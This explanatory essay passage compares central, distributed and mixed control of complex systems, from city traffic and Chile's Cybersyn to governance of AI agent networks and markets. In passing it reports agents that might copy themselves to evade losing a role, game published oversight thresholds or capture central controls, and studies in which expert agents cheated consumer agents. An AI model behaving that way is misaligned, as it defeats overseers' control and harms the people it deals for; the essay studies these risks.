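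Advocates of distributed design use a courtroom as their model. A courtroom works because everyone knows what a judge, a lawyer and a jury are supposed to do, whoever fills those positions. A network would similarly define what an agent in a given role may do and which other agents can challenge it. A labour department's AI system might check whether a company's hiring program treats some groups unfairly, and the courts' system might review another branch of government's risk assessments. In a city, one agent might request green lights for buses while an agent from a different department checks whether poorer districts wait longer as a result.

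The policy kernel in the previous section also checks agents, but it applies one organisation's rules at a single point. Under institutional alignment, several bodies with different purposes would check one another, and people would hold some of the roles. In their *Science* essay, Evans and colleagues take from the American founders the principle that nobody with concentrated power should regulate themselves, and argue that it should also apply to AI.

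They cite an experiment, run by a team that included two of them, as evidence that groups reason better. The team found that models such as DeepSeek-R1 produce something like a debate while working on a hard problem, using different points of view to question and check their reasoning. When the researchers strengthened this pattern, the models became more accurate. Models also developed more of it when training rewarded them only for correct answers.

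That experiment is evidence for dividing up the reasoning, but not for dividing up the objectives. All the "voices" in such a debate come from one model trained towards one goal, like junctions that a city has programmed to carry out its plan. A company and the department that audits it may want opposite things, and the experiment did not test whether AI agents with opposing goals would reliably check one another.

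Institutions also depend on more than job descriptions. A judge who takes bribes can lose the job, an income and a reputation, and can't easily return under a new identity. Evans and colleagues themselves say that agents can copy themselves and split into new versions. An agent that loses a role might therefore return under another name unless the institution can trace its copies. Agents built on the same model may also make the same mistakes as the agents they are supposed to check. Evans and colleagues' essay proposes such institutions but reports no trial of one.

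Bratton and Agüera y Arcas have since developed the idea with James Manyika in *Artificial symbiotic intelligence* (2026), an essay for the DeepMind Institute, which belongs to Google's AI laboratory. They suggest that artificial general intelligence, meaning AI able to do most kinds of intellectual work, may come from societies of agents that can do more together than any one model. They say people will have to learn to govern and live within such networks. All three have ties to Google, which builds AI agents and has an interest in their spread.

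Advocates of distributed design draw support from biology, where single cells combined into larger organisms, and from the growth of human culture. But someone who wanted agents to serve one purpose could also use the example of cells. Although a body is a society of cells, a skin cell cannot leave, and it has no aims of its own that the body has to respect.

### Could AI do the planner's job?

Hayek wrote his essay in response to the Polish economist Oskar Lange, who had defended a form of market socialism. Lange returned to the subject in a 1967 essay, arguing that the computers available by then could quickly solve the equations that a market solves by slow trial and error. In Ashby's terms, a more capable centre can handle more variety. Bar-Yam's ceiling would also rise if a program replaced the chief executive.

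Faster calculation doesn't fully answer Hayek, who objected that nobody has the right numbers to put into the equations. AI systems can help with that problem too. A freight company can record the spare space in every lorry, which is much like the knowledge Hayek's shipper earned his living from. A camera can record the lorry outside the bakery. A language model can read a courier's message about Monday mornings without first turning it into a statistic. Hayek claimed that such knowledge "by its nature" cannot reach a central authority in statistical form. He may still be right, but a central authority no longer has to rely on statistics.

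Helbing argues that the supply of data grows faster than the means to process it. He assumes that processing power doubles every 18 months and data every 12. Over six years, processing power would then grow 16-fold and data 64-fold, so the share of data that computers could process would fall to a quarter of its earlier level. He concludes that many decisions will have to be made locally. But a central planner doesn't need all the data. Most frames from a traffic camera are nearly identical, so a small computer at the junction can discard them and send a count to the centre, which can still make the decision. Helbing also expected that within about ten years, data would double every 12 hours. At that rate, the world's data would grow by a factor of a billion billion in a month, so such growth could not last.

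AI also makes central control harder by increasing the variety of what a centre has to deal with. Evans and colleagues give the example of America's financial regulator hiring business graduates with spreadsheets to catch collusion between AI-assisted trading platforms. The regulator could buy better AI, but so could the traders. A city's traffic computer faces the same problem if drivers' AI agents learn to predict and get around its decisions. Lange's computer would have to keep up with businesses and customers that had computers too.

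Some knowledge also doesn't exist until somebody acts. A commuter may not know how much a quicker journey is worth to them until a toll makes them choose. A courier may find a good route only after taking a wrong turn, and a computer can record that route only after the courier has found it. Hayek made a related point when he noted how much people have to learn in any job after they finish their training. A centre could run its own experiments, such as changing a toll for a week, but it would have to choose which ones to run, and it might never try the turn that led the courier to the good route.

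People may also keep what they know to themselves. If a delivery company's software shortens every courier's time allowance whenever one of them finds a faster route, couriers have reason not to report shortcuts. Better sensors might reveal the route anyway, but they can't make couriers look for more. So Hayek's condition of active cooperation matters even when a centre has plenty of computing power.

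Judging by these arguments, AI seems to remove much of the difficulty of moving and processing local knowledge, but it does less about the discovery of new knowledge and people's willingness to share it. These remaining problems probably matter little in timing traffic lights, where detectors can measure most of what the controller needs, and more in deciding what residents want their streets to be for.

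### The power to refuse

The case for distributed design depends on participants having aims of their own and knowing something useful about how to pursue them. Commuters usually meet both conditions, but a tourist in a hired car who doesn't know the roads may do better by following directions. In an emergency such as a flood, local knowledge can be out of date within minutes, and people who act on it may drive towards the danger.

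It also assumes that people can act on what they know. The courier who knows about the bakery gains nothing if the app fixes the route and penalises any departure. In that case the design is distributed only in the sense that many people carry out the instructions. Couriers need to be able to refuse a route without losing work, and to leave for another company if refusing doesn't help. If every company uses the same routing software, leaving may not help much either.

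Refusing takes time and attention too. Evans and colleagues expect eight billion people eventually to live among trillions of AI agents, and say humans will remain in the loop. Even one trillion would mean 125 agents for every person. Nobody could approve every action these agents took, so other agents would do most of the checking, and people would have to choose the few decisions worth their time.

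Finally, only those who take part can refuse. A resident of a quiet street may know best what overflow traffic does to it and which corner children cross on the way to school. But when drivers choose their own routes, the resident has no route to refuse. The resident's knowledge will affect the result only if the drivers care about it or someone gives the resident a say.

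## The case for mixing the two

Supporters of mixed designs accept much of the case for central control and much of the case for distributed design. They want junctions and drivers to act freely on the information they have, and an organization to have authority over the traffic that ends up on a quiet street. It is hard to decide who should have authority over what, and one sociologist argued that in some systems no division of authority can work.

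### Perrow's dilemma

Charles Perrow developed his theory after the accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear power plant and published it in *Normal Accidents* (1984). He sorted systems by two properties. A system is tightly coupled if one event leads quickly to the next, with little slack to stop or correct it. Its interactions are complex if the parts can affect one another in ways designers didn't expect and operators can't see at the time.

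Tight coupling and complex interactions require different kinds of authority. People in a tightly coupled system have no time for discussion, so they must follow steps that somebody worked out in advance. When interactions are complex, nobody can work out all the steps beforehand, so the people closest to the problem must be free to investigate and improvise.

| | Predictable interactions | Unexpected interactions |
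|---|---|---|
| Tight coupling | Central authority (dams) | Central authority and local discretion, both at once (nuclear power plants) |
| Loose coupling | Either will do (most manufacturing) | Local discretion (universities) |

A fire in a road tunnel could put a city in the top right-hand corner. Fans, signals and barriers must act in the right order within a minute or so, which requires everyone to follow a single plan. If a jammed barrier then traps cars where the fans are blowing the smoke, someone at the tunnel mouth needs to depart from the plan. But staff who are free to do so might also switch off a fan that others are relying on.

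Perrow thought no organisation could demand strict obedience and encourage independent judgement at the same time. He concluded that accidents in systems that need both are "normal", meaning bound to happen eventually, even if rarely. He recommended giving up nuclear power.

### Authority on an aircraft carrier

Rochlin, La Porte and Roberts (1987), in *The Self-Designing High-Reliability Organization*, described an organisation that seemed to combine central control with distributed design. They spent time on American aircraft carriers, where crews launch and land jets on a short, moving deck among fuel and live bombs. A carrier has a steep formal hierarchy, but during flight operations the crew worked almost as equals. Officers from different units argued and negotiated over the next day's flying plan, and a superior gave a direct order only on the rare occasions when they could not agree.

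On the deck, even the lowest-ranking sailor had a duty to halt flight operations if he saw certain dangers, because events moved too fast to send a message up the chain of command. Superiors might criticise a sailor for stopping operations needlessly, but they would not punish him. One senior officer described these arrangements as "overlays" on the formal hierarchy that applied depending on the task or circumstances. In 1991 La Porte and a colleague, Paula Consolini, linked these shifts in authority to the pace of work. Formal rank governed routine tasks, skill counted for more when the pace rose, and in an emergency everyone took up a rehearsed role.

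Crews also checked one another constantly. For every landing, they had to set four engines to suit the aircraft's weight and speed, so that the cables on the deck would stop it safely. Up to a dozen people around the ship listened for mistakes. By April 1987, the carrier *Enterprise* had completed 250,000 such landings, with about a million engine settings, and had no record of losing an aircraft to a wrong setting.

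Perrow's side replied that a good record doesn't prove that an organisation has escaped the dilemma. The political scientist Scott Sagan collected near misses from the handling of American nuclear weapons, which have never detonated by accident. He argued that extra safeguards make a system more complex, and so can help cause the accidents they are meant to prevent. But Leveson, Dulac and colleagues (2009) point out in *Moving Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations* that the same near misses could support either side. They could show how lucky the weapons crews were, or how well the safeguards worked.

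Leveson and colleagues think both sides misclassified their examples. The carriers were less tightly coupled than they looked, because crews could usually delay or divert an aircraft, especially in peacetime, when the researchers visited. The carriers therefore don't refute Perrow's claim about the hardest cases. The early studies also covered only parts of larger organisations, and *Organizing for Reliability* describes those parts as not necessarily representative of the whole.

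Engineers can often choose how tightly a system's parts are coupled, so on this view Perrow was wrong to treat coupling as a fixed property of an industry. Air traffic control is safe largely because its designers divided the sky into sectors and kept aircraft far enough apart for controllers to correct their mistakes. A city could similarly keep one tunnel lane empty for escape. But looser designs are often less efficient, and that lane would go unused on an ordinary day.

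The sailor also had authority only to halt operations, which on a carrier at sea almost always leads to a safe state. At a busy airport, some pilots who abandoned a landing have come dangerously close to aircraft taking off from a crossing runway. Leveson and colleagues argue that the individual pilot can't solve this problem. Somebody with a view of the whole airport has to change the procedures or the runways so that abandoning a landing is safe.

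This suggests one workable way to mix the designs, which is to have a central body make stopping safe in advance and let anyone on the spot decide to stop. For example, a city could let any attendant close the tunnel if planners had already found a diversion that wouldn't block ambulances. This rule wouldn't help when there is no safe state to return to, such as when smoke has already trapped people inside.

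### Overlapping authorities

Perrow and his critics were discussing authority within one organisation, but several bodies usually govern a city's roads. In 1961 Vincent Ostrom and two colleagues used the word "polycentric" for metropolitan areas with many formally independent centres of decision-making. Elinor Ostrom, his wife, developed the idea through studies of police forces, irrigation systems and fisheries, and shared the Nobel prize in economics in 2009.

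Polycentric governance could deal with overflow traffic in several steps. A residents' association might first close its streets to through traffic during school hours, since its members know where children cross. If cars then move to the next neighbourhood, the two associations can negotiate. If they can't agree, the city can settle the dispute, because it has authority over both neighbourhoods and the main road between them. A regional body can deal with commuters from outside the city. The areas these bodies cover overlap, so a resident ignored by one can try another. Each body can also experiment without imposing its mistakes on everyone.

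In *Governing the Commons* (1990), Elinor Ostrom identified features shared by long-lasting local arrangements for managing shared resources. People who lived under the rules could help change them, and enforcers answered to the users. Penalties started small, and disputes were cheap to settle. In larger systems, small bodies formed part of bigger ones. Her research on police also suggested that the best size depends on the task. Small forces tended to do well at patrolling and answering calls, while larger forces were better suited to running a crime laboratory.

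Much of her evidence came from farmers and fishers who could watch one another for years. AI agents may meet only once, and there may be no larger body to settle their disputes. In *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a report for the Australian government, Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) distinguish three situations, in each of which a company holds fewer of the necessary controls than in the one before. An insurer that owns every agent in its claims process can govern all of them itself. Companies that send agents to a shared marketplace depend on rules they have agreed with others. On the open internet there is no central authority, and any governance has to emerge from many separate bodies.

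### Beer's five functions

Stafford Beer, a British cybernetician, used Ashby's idea of variety to work out what an organisation needs in order to survive in a changing world. His viable system model, which he set out in *Brain of the Firm* (1972), has five functions. In city traffic they might work like this:

1. Operations do the work. Each junction times its own lights.
2. Coordination stops the operating units from disturbing one another. Neighbouring junctions exchange their timings so that they don't send queues towards each other.
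3. Control looks after the whole system in the present. A traffic centre allocates money, enforces a minimum green time for pedestrians and sends inspectors to check junctions directly.
4. Intelligence looks outward and ahead. Planners estimate how much traffic a new housing estate will bring.
5. Policy decides what the system is for, and settles conflicts between present needs and future ones. The council does this for the city.

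The model repeats at every level. A district that operates some of the city's roads should have its own five functions, and so should the region that contains the city. Beer wanted each level to limit the freedom of the level below only as much as needed to hold the whole together. If a unit can't correct a fault within a set time, an alarm alerts the next level up, so local managers keep control of most problems but can't hide a serious one indefinitely.

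### What Chile built

Beer had a chance to apply the model in Chile, where Salvador Allende's government was nationalising industry. In 1971 Fernando Flores, a young official, asked him to help manage the new state companies. Their plan, Project Cybersyn, had four parts. Telex machines would connect the companies to Santiago, the capital. A program called Cyberstride would examine daily figures, such as output and absences, and flag unusual changes. An economic simulator would let officials try out policies. The fourth part was an operations room with seven armchairs, where officials would discuss the results shown on wall screens.

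Beer saw this as a way to protect local autonomy. The factory would get a warning first and have time to deal with the problem before managers at a higher level heard about it. He also wanted workers to help model their own factories. But a ministry that receives daily figures and sets the deadline could also use the system to give orders. In January 1973 the British newspaper *The Observer* ran a story about the system under the headline "Chile run by computer".

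Both accounts misdescribe the project. According to the historian Eden Medina's *Cybernetic Revolutionaries* (2011), its engineers worked mostly with managers and technicians when they modelled factories, and involved few workers. Cyberstride processed some factory data, but the simulator remained experimental and the operations room was a prototype that never ran the economy.

The telex network was the most useful part of Chile's Project Cybersyn. During a strike by truck owners in October 1972, people on the spot used it to report where supplies were short and which roads were open, and government officials used those reports to direct the trucks still running. The military coup of September 1973 ended the project.

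Beer later recalled explaining the five functions to Allende. He was about to say that the fifth stood for the president when Allende said it was "the people". Beer's diagram included a role for deciding what the economy was for, but it could not determine who should fill that role.

### When every agent passes its check

The designs so far let the centre leave local units alone while each appears to be working properly. Three researchers at the AI laboratory of Santander, a Spanish bank, give a reason why that may not be enough. In *Compliant with Local Controls, Collectively Discriminatory* (2026), de la Chica Rodríguez, Vera Díaz and Delgado Romero consider programs that approve or refuse loans. Some applicants have "thin files", meaning that they have short or sparse credit records. As a group they are just as likely to repay as everyone else, but the programs are less certain about them.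 Each program calculates a cautious score:

$$\hat{r} = \mu - \lambda s + \epsilon$$

Here $\mu$ is the estimate of how creditworthy the applicant is, $s$ is the uncertainty for that applicant's group, $\lambda$ is the program's caution and $\epsilon$ is random error. Suppose two applicants both have an estimate of 0.60, $\lambda$ is 0.3, the random error is zero and the program approves scores of 0.50 or more. If the uncertainty is 0.30 for the first applicant and 0.65 for the second, who has a thin credit file, their scores are 0.51 and 0.405, so only the first gets a loan.

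The bank checks that each program treats applicants with the same score alike. Every program passes, because the two applicants have different scores. But together the programs approve fewer people with little credit history, and nobody has checked the overall approval rates.

The researchers simulated 200 such programs. The gap between the groups' approval rates grew from 5 percentage points to 41, although no program failed its own check. They then added a central monitor that could reduce the authority of the most cautious programs and correct their caution whenever the gap exceeded 5 points. The monitor held the gap at 5.2 points.

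These figures don't estimate what would happen in a bank, because the researchers set the programs' caution to rise over time and gave the central monitor an exact, immediate reading of the gap. The example also depends on a weak local check. Anyone who compared one program's approval rates for the two groups could have found the problem without looking at the other 199.

Some violations appear only in the combined result. Suppose five programs assess each application in turn, and each passes everyone with a full file but only 96% of those with thin files. Each program's gap is 4 percentage points, within a limit of 5. If the refusals are independent, only $0.96^5$, or about 82%, of the thin-file applicants pass all five, so the overall gap is about 18 points. Checking each program more carefully wouldn't reveal this unless somebody also followed applicants through the whole process.

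The proposed remedy, called ARIA, combines such monitoring with adjustable authority. Its five levels range from having a person review everything an agent produces before it takes effect to letting the agent act alone and auditing it afterwards. But de la Chica Rodríguez and colleagues say a bank should narrow or reject the remedy for a particular use if it can't measure the collective result, if important actions bypass the points where it enforces its rules, if monitoring is too slow, or if the interventions harm customers or the business unacceptably. They also exclude principles that are hard to measure, such as dignity. Someone still has to decide how much harm is unacceptable, and the researchers acknowledge that a bank testing its own system has an incentive to find that it works.

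### Federal and market schemes

Parra-Orlandoni, Schnyder and Mallet (2026) want to apply a mixed design to AI across a whole society. In *The Digital Gorilla*, they treat some AI systems as a fourth centre of power, alongside people, the state and businesses. They say this describes the systems' effects and doesn't make them persons. Their model is American federalism, which divides power so that no one body can decide everything.

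In their scheme, communities could refuse to have an AI system in their area, people could overrule it in high-stakes cases, and its authority would expire unless somebody renewed it. Central bodies would investigate harm, require companies to act in the interests of those affected, and ban AI from some decisions, such as criminal sentencing. The local veto could cause the problem the neighbouring residents' associations faced. If one district refuses a program that sends traffic through its streets, the traffic may go to a district that never agreed to take more.

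In *Distributional AGI Safety* (2025), Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues at Google DeepMind prefer a regulated market. Like Bratton and colleagues, they think that artificial general intelligence might first appear in a network of agents. Their scheme has four layers of protection: market design, minimum safety standards for each agent, network monitoring, and outside regulation.

Inside the market, agents would be free to trade services, but each would need a permanent identity linked to a legal owner. For risky tasks, an agent would also deposit a bond, which it would lose if it behaved maliciously or negligently. Agents would pay for the costs they impose on others, as drivers would under Pigou's toll. For example, an agent that fills a shared database with 95% redundant text makes searches slower and less accurate for everyone, so it would pay a higher fee than one that adds something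 new.

How closed the market is also matters. *Virtual Agent Economies* (2025), an earlier paper by Tomašev and others, distinguishes sealed markets from those that let agents affect the outside world. It suggests that high-risk industries may need to test agents in a sealed market first. But a fully sealed market could do little useful work, and every opening means that mistakes can affect the outside world.

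Tomašev and colleagues say the four layers would provide strong protection if their failures are largely uncorrelated. If each layer independently missed one dangerous event in ten, all four would miss only one in 10,000. If all four relied on the same faulty AI model, they might miss the same one in ten. The researchers have not tested the complete scheme and say many of its parts remain to be developed.

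### Moving authority between levels

Every mixed design needs a rule for when a matter goes to the centre. Parra-Orlandoni and colleagues would temporarily centralise some functions when AI advances quickly and creates risks across society, then decentralise them again when central rules become too rigid. Possible triggers include a measure of market concentration or complaints from people the system affects. But the paper doesn't give values for these triggers, and whoever sets those values will largely determine when the centre takes over.

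The trigger may also have to be secret. Tomašev and colleagues want to hide the exact conditions because agents could learn to game the market by staying just below a published threshold. But secrecy makes the decision harder to challenge, and it conflicts with Ostrom's finding that people who live under lasting rules can usually help change them. Tomašev and colleagues also warn that powerful people, or the agents themselves, might capture the central controls. Parra-Orlandoni and colleagues suggest independent boards that could revoke emergency powers, but someone would still have to appoint the boards.

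Automatic controls can move authority very quickly. In the proposed agent market, a circuit breaker could first slow particular agents or charge them more, and then, if necessary, pause all but essential activity, rather like the trading pause in the 2010 flash crash. Analysts would identify the problem before full activity resumed. The speed of such a system depends on how soon it can detect trouble, and ARIA's authors propose a measure that might give an early warning:

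$$M_2 = 1 - \frac{D_{JS}}{\log 2}$$

The Jensen–Shannon divergence, $D_{JS}$, measures how much the mix of agents' actions differs from the mix the bank expected. $M_2$ is 1 if the two mixes are identical and 0 if they have no actions in common. In a city, $M_2$ would fall if navigation agents suddenly sent far more cars than usual past the hospital, even if each route was legal.

In a simulation, this measure typically gave a warning 65 steps before a violation, compared with 12 for a monitor that counted only prohibited actions. Most of that advantage came from the simulation's design, which included a 70-step period when the mix of harmless actions changed first. If the first sign of trouble were a prohibited action, the measure might give no earlier warning than the monitor.

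Under ARIA, the system can reduce an agent's authority immediately, but restoring it takes longer because it requires formal human approval and, for important uses, independent validation. That seems sensible for a single agent, but across a whole network, a series of small alarms could leave almost everything under central control. Expiry dates on restrictions would counter this if reviewers had time to consider each one instead of renewing it automatically. Parra-Orlandoni and colleagues also warn of "governance theater", in which committees multiply but decisions stall.

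So authority can probably move fast enough when the response is to slow or stop something and a safe state exists, but this is much less likely when somebody must work out a new plan. The carrier crews could change roles quickly because they had practised, but practice can't prepare a network for interactions that nobody has foreseen.

### Different positions at different levels

Mixed designs ask people to hold more than one position. The sailor on the carrier was a managed person for most of the day, but acted as an operator when he halted flight operations. A resident may be a goal-setter in the neighbourhood association, a participant on the main road and an outsider in the next district, where the association's street closure sends traffic. People need to know which position they hold at a given moment. For example, an attendant who is allowed to close the tunnel, but thinks only the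 control room may do so, will waste time calling the control room.

The Navy spent a lot of time teaching people this. Almost the entire crew of a carrier changed about every 40 months, and Rochlin and colleagues described the ship as one enormous school. When the Navy shortened one carrier's preparation by two weeks, the crew completed its exercise, but the risks were visibly higher. A city can train its tunnel staff this way, but not everyone who uses the roads.

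Overlapping bodies also take up people's time. A parent who works evenings may miss the association's meeting on Monday and the city's hearing on Thursday, while a company can pay someone to attend both. Adding places to object can therefore give the most influence to those who already have it.

The loan applicant may have no way to act at any level. ARIA's designers want to give affected communities ways to contest the rules, but an applicant may not know that a program refused the loan because of a limited credit history. Even if the central monitor narrows the gap between the groups, the applicant still needs an explanation and someone with the authority to reconsider the decision.

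## Whose objectives the network serves

A bank can show a refused applicant how its program calculated the score, but explaining why the program should be so cautious is harder, because that depends on what the bank wants from its lending. Every network requires similar choices about goals, and supporters of central and distributed design disagree about who should make them.

### Choosing a goal function

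One of Helbing's objections to central control would hold even if the centre had complete information. An optimisation program needs a goal function, a formula that scores each possible outcome. Helbing asks whether a ruler should maximise income per head, life expectancy, sustainability, peace or something else, and says no scientific method can pick the right one. A post on his blog FuturICT (2019) adds that a goal function has only one dimension, since a program needs a single scale to rank outcomes.

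A designer who combines several aims in one formula has to decide how much weight to give each. Suppose a new signal plan saves drivers 100 hours a day and makes the nights noisier in 50 homes. If the city treats a noisy night in one home as equal to one hour of delay, the plan brings a net gain of 50 hours a day, but at three hours per noisy night it brings a net loss of 50. Engineers can measure the delay and the noise, and economists can estimate what people would pay for quiet, but somebody still has to decide whether willingness to pay is the right test.

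Carissimo and Korecki criticise a belief they think is common in engineering, that optimisation fails only because the method isn't powerful enough. In this example, a faster computer would find the best plan sooner at either exchange rate, but the extra speed wouldn't help decide which rate to use.

Helbing's example of a bad goal is less convincing. He blames the climate crisis on the use of income per head as a goal, but companies would have burned coal for profit even if nobody had calculated national income. The crisis looks at least as much like Pigou's road without a toll, where people ignore the harm they do to others.

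His remedy is pluralism, in which different groups pursue different goals. This works when each group can have its own result, such as when one district widens its pavements and another widens its roads. But a shared junction can't give the same ten seconds of green light to both the main road and the side street.

### A vote with no winner

The city could let people vote on the goal. Suppose three groups of equal size rank speed, quiet and safety like this:

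| Group | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commuters | Speed | Safety | Quiet |
| Residents | Quiet | Speed | Safety |
| Parents | Safety | Quiet | Speed |

Commuters and residents both prefer speed to safety, so speed wins that vote by two to one. Safety beats quiet by the same margin, and quiet beats speed. Each group's ranking is consistent, but the majority's preferences go in a circle.

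If the council votes between two goals and then between the winner and the third, the third always wins, so whoever sets the order of the votes chooses the goal. For example, if the first vote is between speed and safety, speed wins and then loses to quiet.

The economist Kenneth Arrow published a more general result in 1951. In its standard later form, his theorem applies to any finite group of two or more people with at least three options. Each person ranks all the options, with ties allowed. A rule must turn these rankings into one ranking for the group, which also covers every option and contains no cycles. No rule can satisfy all four of these conditions:

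1. It works for every possible combination of individual rankings.
2. If everyone prefers one option to another, the group's ranking does too.
3. The group's ranking of any two options depends only on how each person ranks those two.
4. No single person is a dictator, meaning someone whose every strict preference becomes the group's preference whatever the others want.

Majority voting breaks the first condition, because the rankings in the table produce a cycle. A points system avoids the cycle but breaks the third condition. If each group gives two points to its first choice and one to its second, all three goals get three points. If parents then move speed above quiet but keep safety first, speed rises to four points and beats safety, which still has three, although no group has changed how it ranks the two.

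The theorem doesn't mean every vote ends in a cycle. If the choice is between speed limits of 20, 30 and 40 miles per hour, and everyone likes a limit less the further it is from their favourite, the middle voter's favourite can't lose a majority vote. Cycles become possible when people disagree about several things at once, as they often do about streets.

### Two replies to Arrow

One reply, which the economist Amartya Sen developed, is that rankings leave out how much people care. If the city can measure each group's gains on a common scale, it can add them up, and Arrow's theorem no longer applies.

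| Group | Speed | Safety | Quiet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commuters | 6 | 5 | 0 |
| Residents | 2 | 0 | 9 |
| Parents | 0 | 10 | 7 |
| Total | 8 | 15 | 16 |

These numbers fit the earlier rankings, and quiet now wins. But somebody must decide that one point means the same amount of welfare for a commuter as for a parent. If a commuter's point is worth two, safety wins by 20 to 16. People who know how the city will use their answers also have a reason to exaggerate. The city must still choose whether to maximise the total or give priority to whoever does worst.

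The other reply is that a city needs a fair way to choose a goal, even if no goal is uniquely right. An elected council could publish its formula, hear objections and reconsider the weights every few years. Residents who lost might accept the result because they had a real chance to change it. *Governing AI Agents with Democratic 'Algorithmic Institutions'* (Almeida, Filgueiras and Mendonça, 2026) similarly argues that people should define and record AI agents' objectives, so that others can trace responsibility for what an agent does to a person.

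Most democracies already rely on procedures of this kind, despite their weaknesses. The order of votes can decide the result, and people outside the city have no vote on the traffic it sends them. Opponents can still challenge a published formula, but when a result comes from thousands of separate decisions, there may be no formula and nobody who has to defend the result.

### What the centre can count

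A central program can optimise only for what somebody has measured. The political scientist James C. Scott explored the consequences in *Seeing Like a State* (1998), where he used "legibility" to mean the way states simplify and standardise a society so that officials can count, tax and direct it from a distance.

His opening example is German forestry in the eighteenth and nineteenth centuries. Officials wanted revenue from timber, so they reduced the forest to a table of wood volumes. Foresters then replaced mixed woods with rows of a single species, which were easier to count and cut. The first planting grew well, but later ones often did worse as the soil deteriorated. Villagers also lost grazing, firewood and medicinal plants, none of which had appeared in the table.

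Scott accepted that legibility has good uses, such as helping a state find people to vaccinate. He also thought large companies simplified things much as states do. A hospital algorithm that Ziad Obermeyer and colleagues examined in *Science* in 2019 shows how software can simplify in this way. American health systems used it to choose the sickest patients for extra care, but it predicted each patient's future medical costs, which were easier to measure than sickness.

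The algorithm predicted costs about equally well for Black and white patients. But the health system spent less on Black patients than on equally ill white patients, partly because they had poorer access to care. At the score that qualified patients automatically, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic conditions and white patients 3.8. The researchers calculated that removing this gap would raise the Black share of those selected from 17.7% to 46.5%. When they worked with the manufacturer to change the algorithm's objective from predicting cost to predicting a mixture of health and cost, the bias fell by 84%.

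A city that tries to reduce delay could make the same mistake. Its road detectors count waiting cars, but not the elderly man who has stopped crossing the road because the green light is too short for him. If he stays at home, measured delay may even fall. Distributed control doesn't solve this problem, because a junction that times its own lights with the same detectors will also miss him, but central control can repeat one omission across the whole city.

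### A toll for rich and poor drivers

Letting drivers decide for themselves can also favour some of them. On Pigou's two roads, total travel time is lowest when half the drivers take the second road, which saves them 30 minutes. Suppose the richer half of drivers value an hour at £24 and the poorer half value it at £6. The saving is then worth £12 to a richer driver and £3 to a poorer one.

Any toll between £3 and £12 produces the best split. Every richer driver pays it and every poorer driver stays on the slow road. If a few richer drivers left the toll road, it would become faster and they would return. If a few poorer drivers switched to it, the toll would be more than the time saved was worth to them. Average travel time falls from 60 minutes to 45, but poorer drivers' journeys still take 60.

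The city could get the same average travel time by letting each driver use the fast road on alternate days. The toll looks better only when the benefits are measured in money, because it gives the time to people who will pay more for it. Its benefits, including the revenue, average £6 per driver, compared with £3.75 for the alternating scheme. But willingness to pay also depends on income, so a nurse who is late for a shift may value the half hour highly and still be unable to afford the toll.

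The city could return the money in equal payments to all drivers, whichever road they use. Compared with free roads, each driver's gain would then be:

| Toll | Richer driver, no rebate | Poorer driver, no rebate | Richer driver, equal rebate | Poorer driver, equal rebate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| £4 | £8 | £0 | £10 | £2 |
| £8 | £4 | £0 | £8 | £4 |
| £11 | £1 | £0 | £6.50 | £5.50 |

With a rebate, everyone gains, and a higher toll within the range divides the gain more equally. But the payment must not depend on using the toll road, or it would partly cancel the toll. Paying only drivers might also encourage people to start driving. If the city pays all residents, each driver gets less, but people who live beside the slow road get some compensation for the traffic. The poorer driver still arrives no earlier. Somebody at the centre also has to decide who receives the money.

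### Agents that trade for people

AI agents could make many more such choices on people's behalf. In *Magentic Marketplace*, Bansal, Hua and colleagues (2025) built a simulated market to test how well this would work. Assistant agents represented customers, and service agents represented restaurants or building contractors. The larger version had 100 customers and 300 businesses, all invented. An assistant could search for businesses, exchange messages with them, receive offers and pay.

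Each customer wanted particular items and features, such as a certain dish and outdoor seating. The researchers scored a purchase as

$$U = V \times F - P$$

where $V$ is the value of meeting the whole request, $F$ is 1 if the purchase meets it and 0 otherwise, and $P$ is the price. They set $V$ at twice the average price of the items. If a meal usually costs $20, a customer who pays $18 for exactly the right one gains $22. A customer who pays $18 at a restaurant without the outdoor seating loses the full $18.

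When a perfect search gave the assistants the three best matches, customers' total gain came close to the maximum with GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. The gain was lower with ordinary search, and lower still with longer lists of businesses. When the list grew from three results to a hundred, the gain fell by 4.3% with GPT-4o and by 65.4% with Claude Sonnet 4.

The assistants also favoured whichever business made the first offer, accepting that offer 60 to 100% of the time, depending on the model and the market, and hardly ever accepting the third. Bansal and colleagues report a 10- to 30-fold advantage for replying first. A customer loses nothing by taking the first of several equal offers, but in a market full of such assistants, a restaurant would gain more from replying faster than from serving better meals. Nobody chose speed of reply as the market's objective. The researchers attribute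 the customers' losses to the agents' mistakes, since every assistant had instructions to serve its customer.

Later work has found related effects in other settings. *Competitive Market Behavior of LLMs* (2026) reports that the first offer in a trading experiment influenced the opening offers of agents on the other side. *A Cue's Hidden Price* (2026) measured how much sellers' marketing could sway AI shoppers and found a strong bias towards options that came first.

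*PriceBench* (Kireyev, 2026) gave 28 models 3,600 choices among real New York hotels. Five of them, all fairly small, picked the first hotel listed in at least 88% of cases, so a website could control their bookings by reordering the list. The other 23 responded to the hotels' features. Because the models saw all the options at once, the result doesn't show whether they would wait for a second offer.

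The models that did compare hotels weighed price differently. Given the same pairs of hotels, GPT-5.4 booked rooms averaging $247 a night, while Phi-4 Mini's averaged $393. Even within the GPT-5.4 family, the largest model would pay about $107 for an extra point in a hotel's review score, and the smallest about $500. A travel company that switched to a cheaper model could therefore change what its customers buy, even if their instructions stayed the same.

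Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) describes a December 2025 experiment in which Claude models bought and sold real belongings for 69 of the company's employees, who couldn't intervene once trading began. The employees carried out the trades from one market, where the agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000. In parallel markets, some people had a stronger model, Opus 4.5, and others a weaker one, Haiku 4.5. For the same item, Opus earned sellers an average of $2.68 more than Haiku and saved buyers an average of $2.45. The median price was $12. One broken bicycle sold for $65 with Opus and $38 with Haiku.

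Yet people rated the deals as equally fair whichever model had made them. The participants were volunteers from the company that makes both models, so the size of the gap may not carry over to other markets. But the experiment suggests that people with better agents can get better deals without the others noticing, in which case complaints would be a poor way to detect the advantage.

Some sellers, such as mechanics, also know more than buyers about what the buyers need. In *LLM-Agent Interactions on Markets with Information Asymmetries* (2026), expert agents often cheated consumer agents over repeated rounds, because the consumers seemed to look mainly at the price.

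### User, deployer and platform

Each assistant in Magentic Marketplace served one person, but a commercial agent may have to deal with a user who wants a low price, a deployer (the company that offers the agent) that earns commission, and a platform that wants visitors to see its advertisements.

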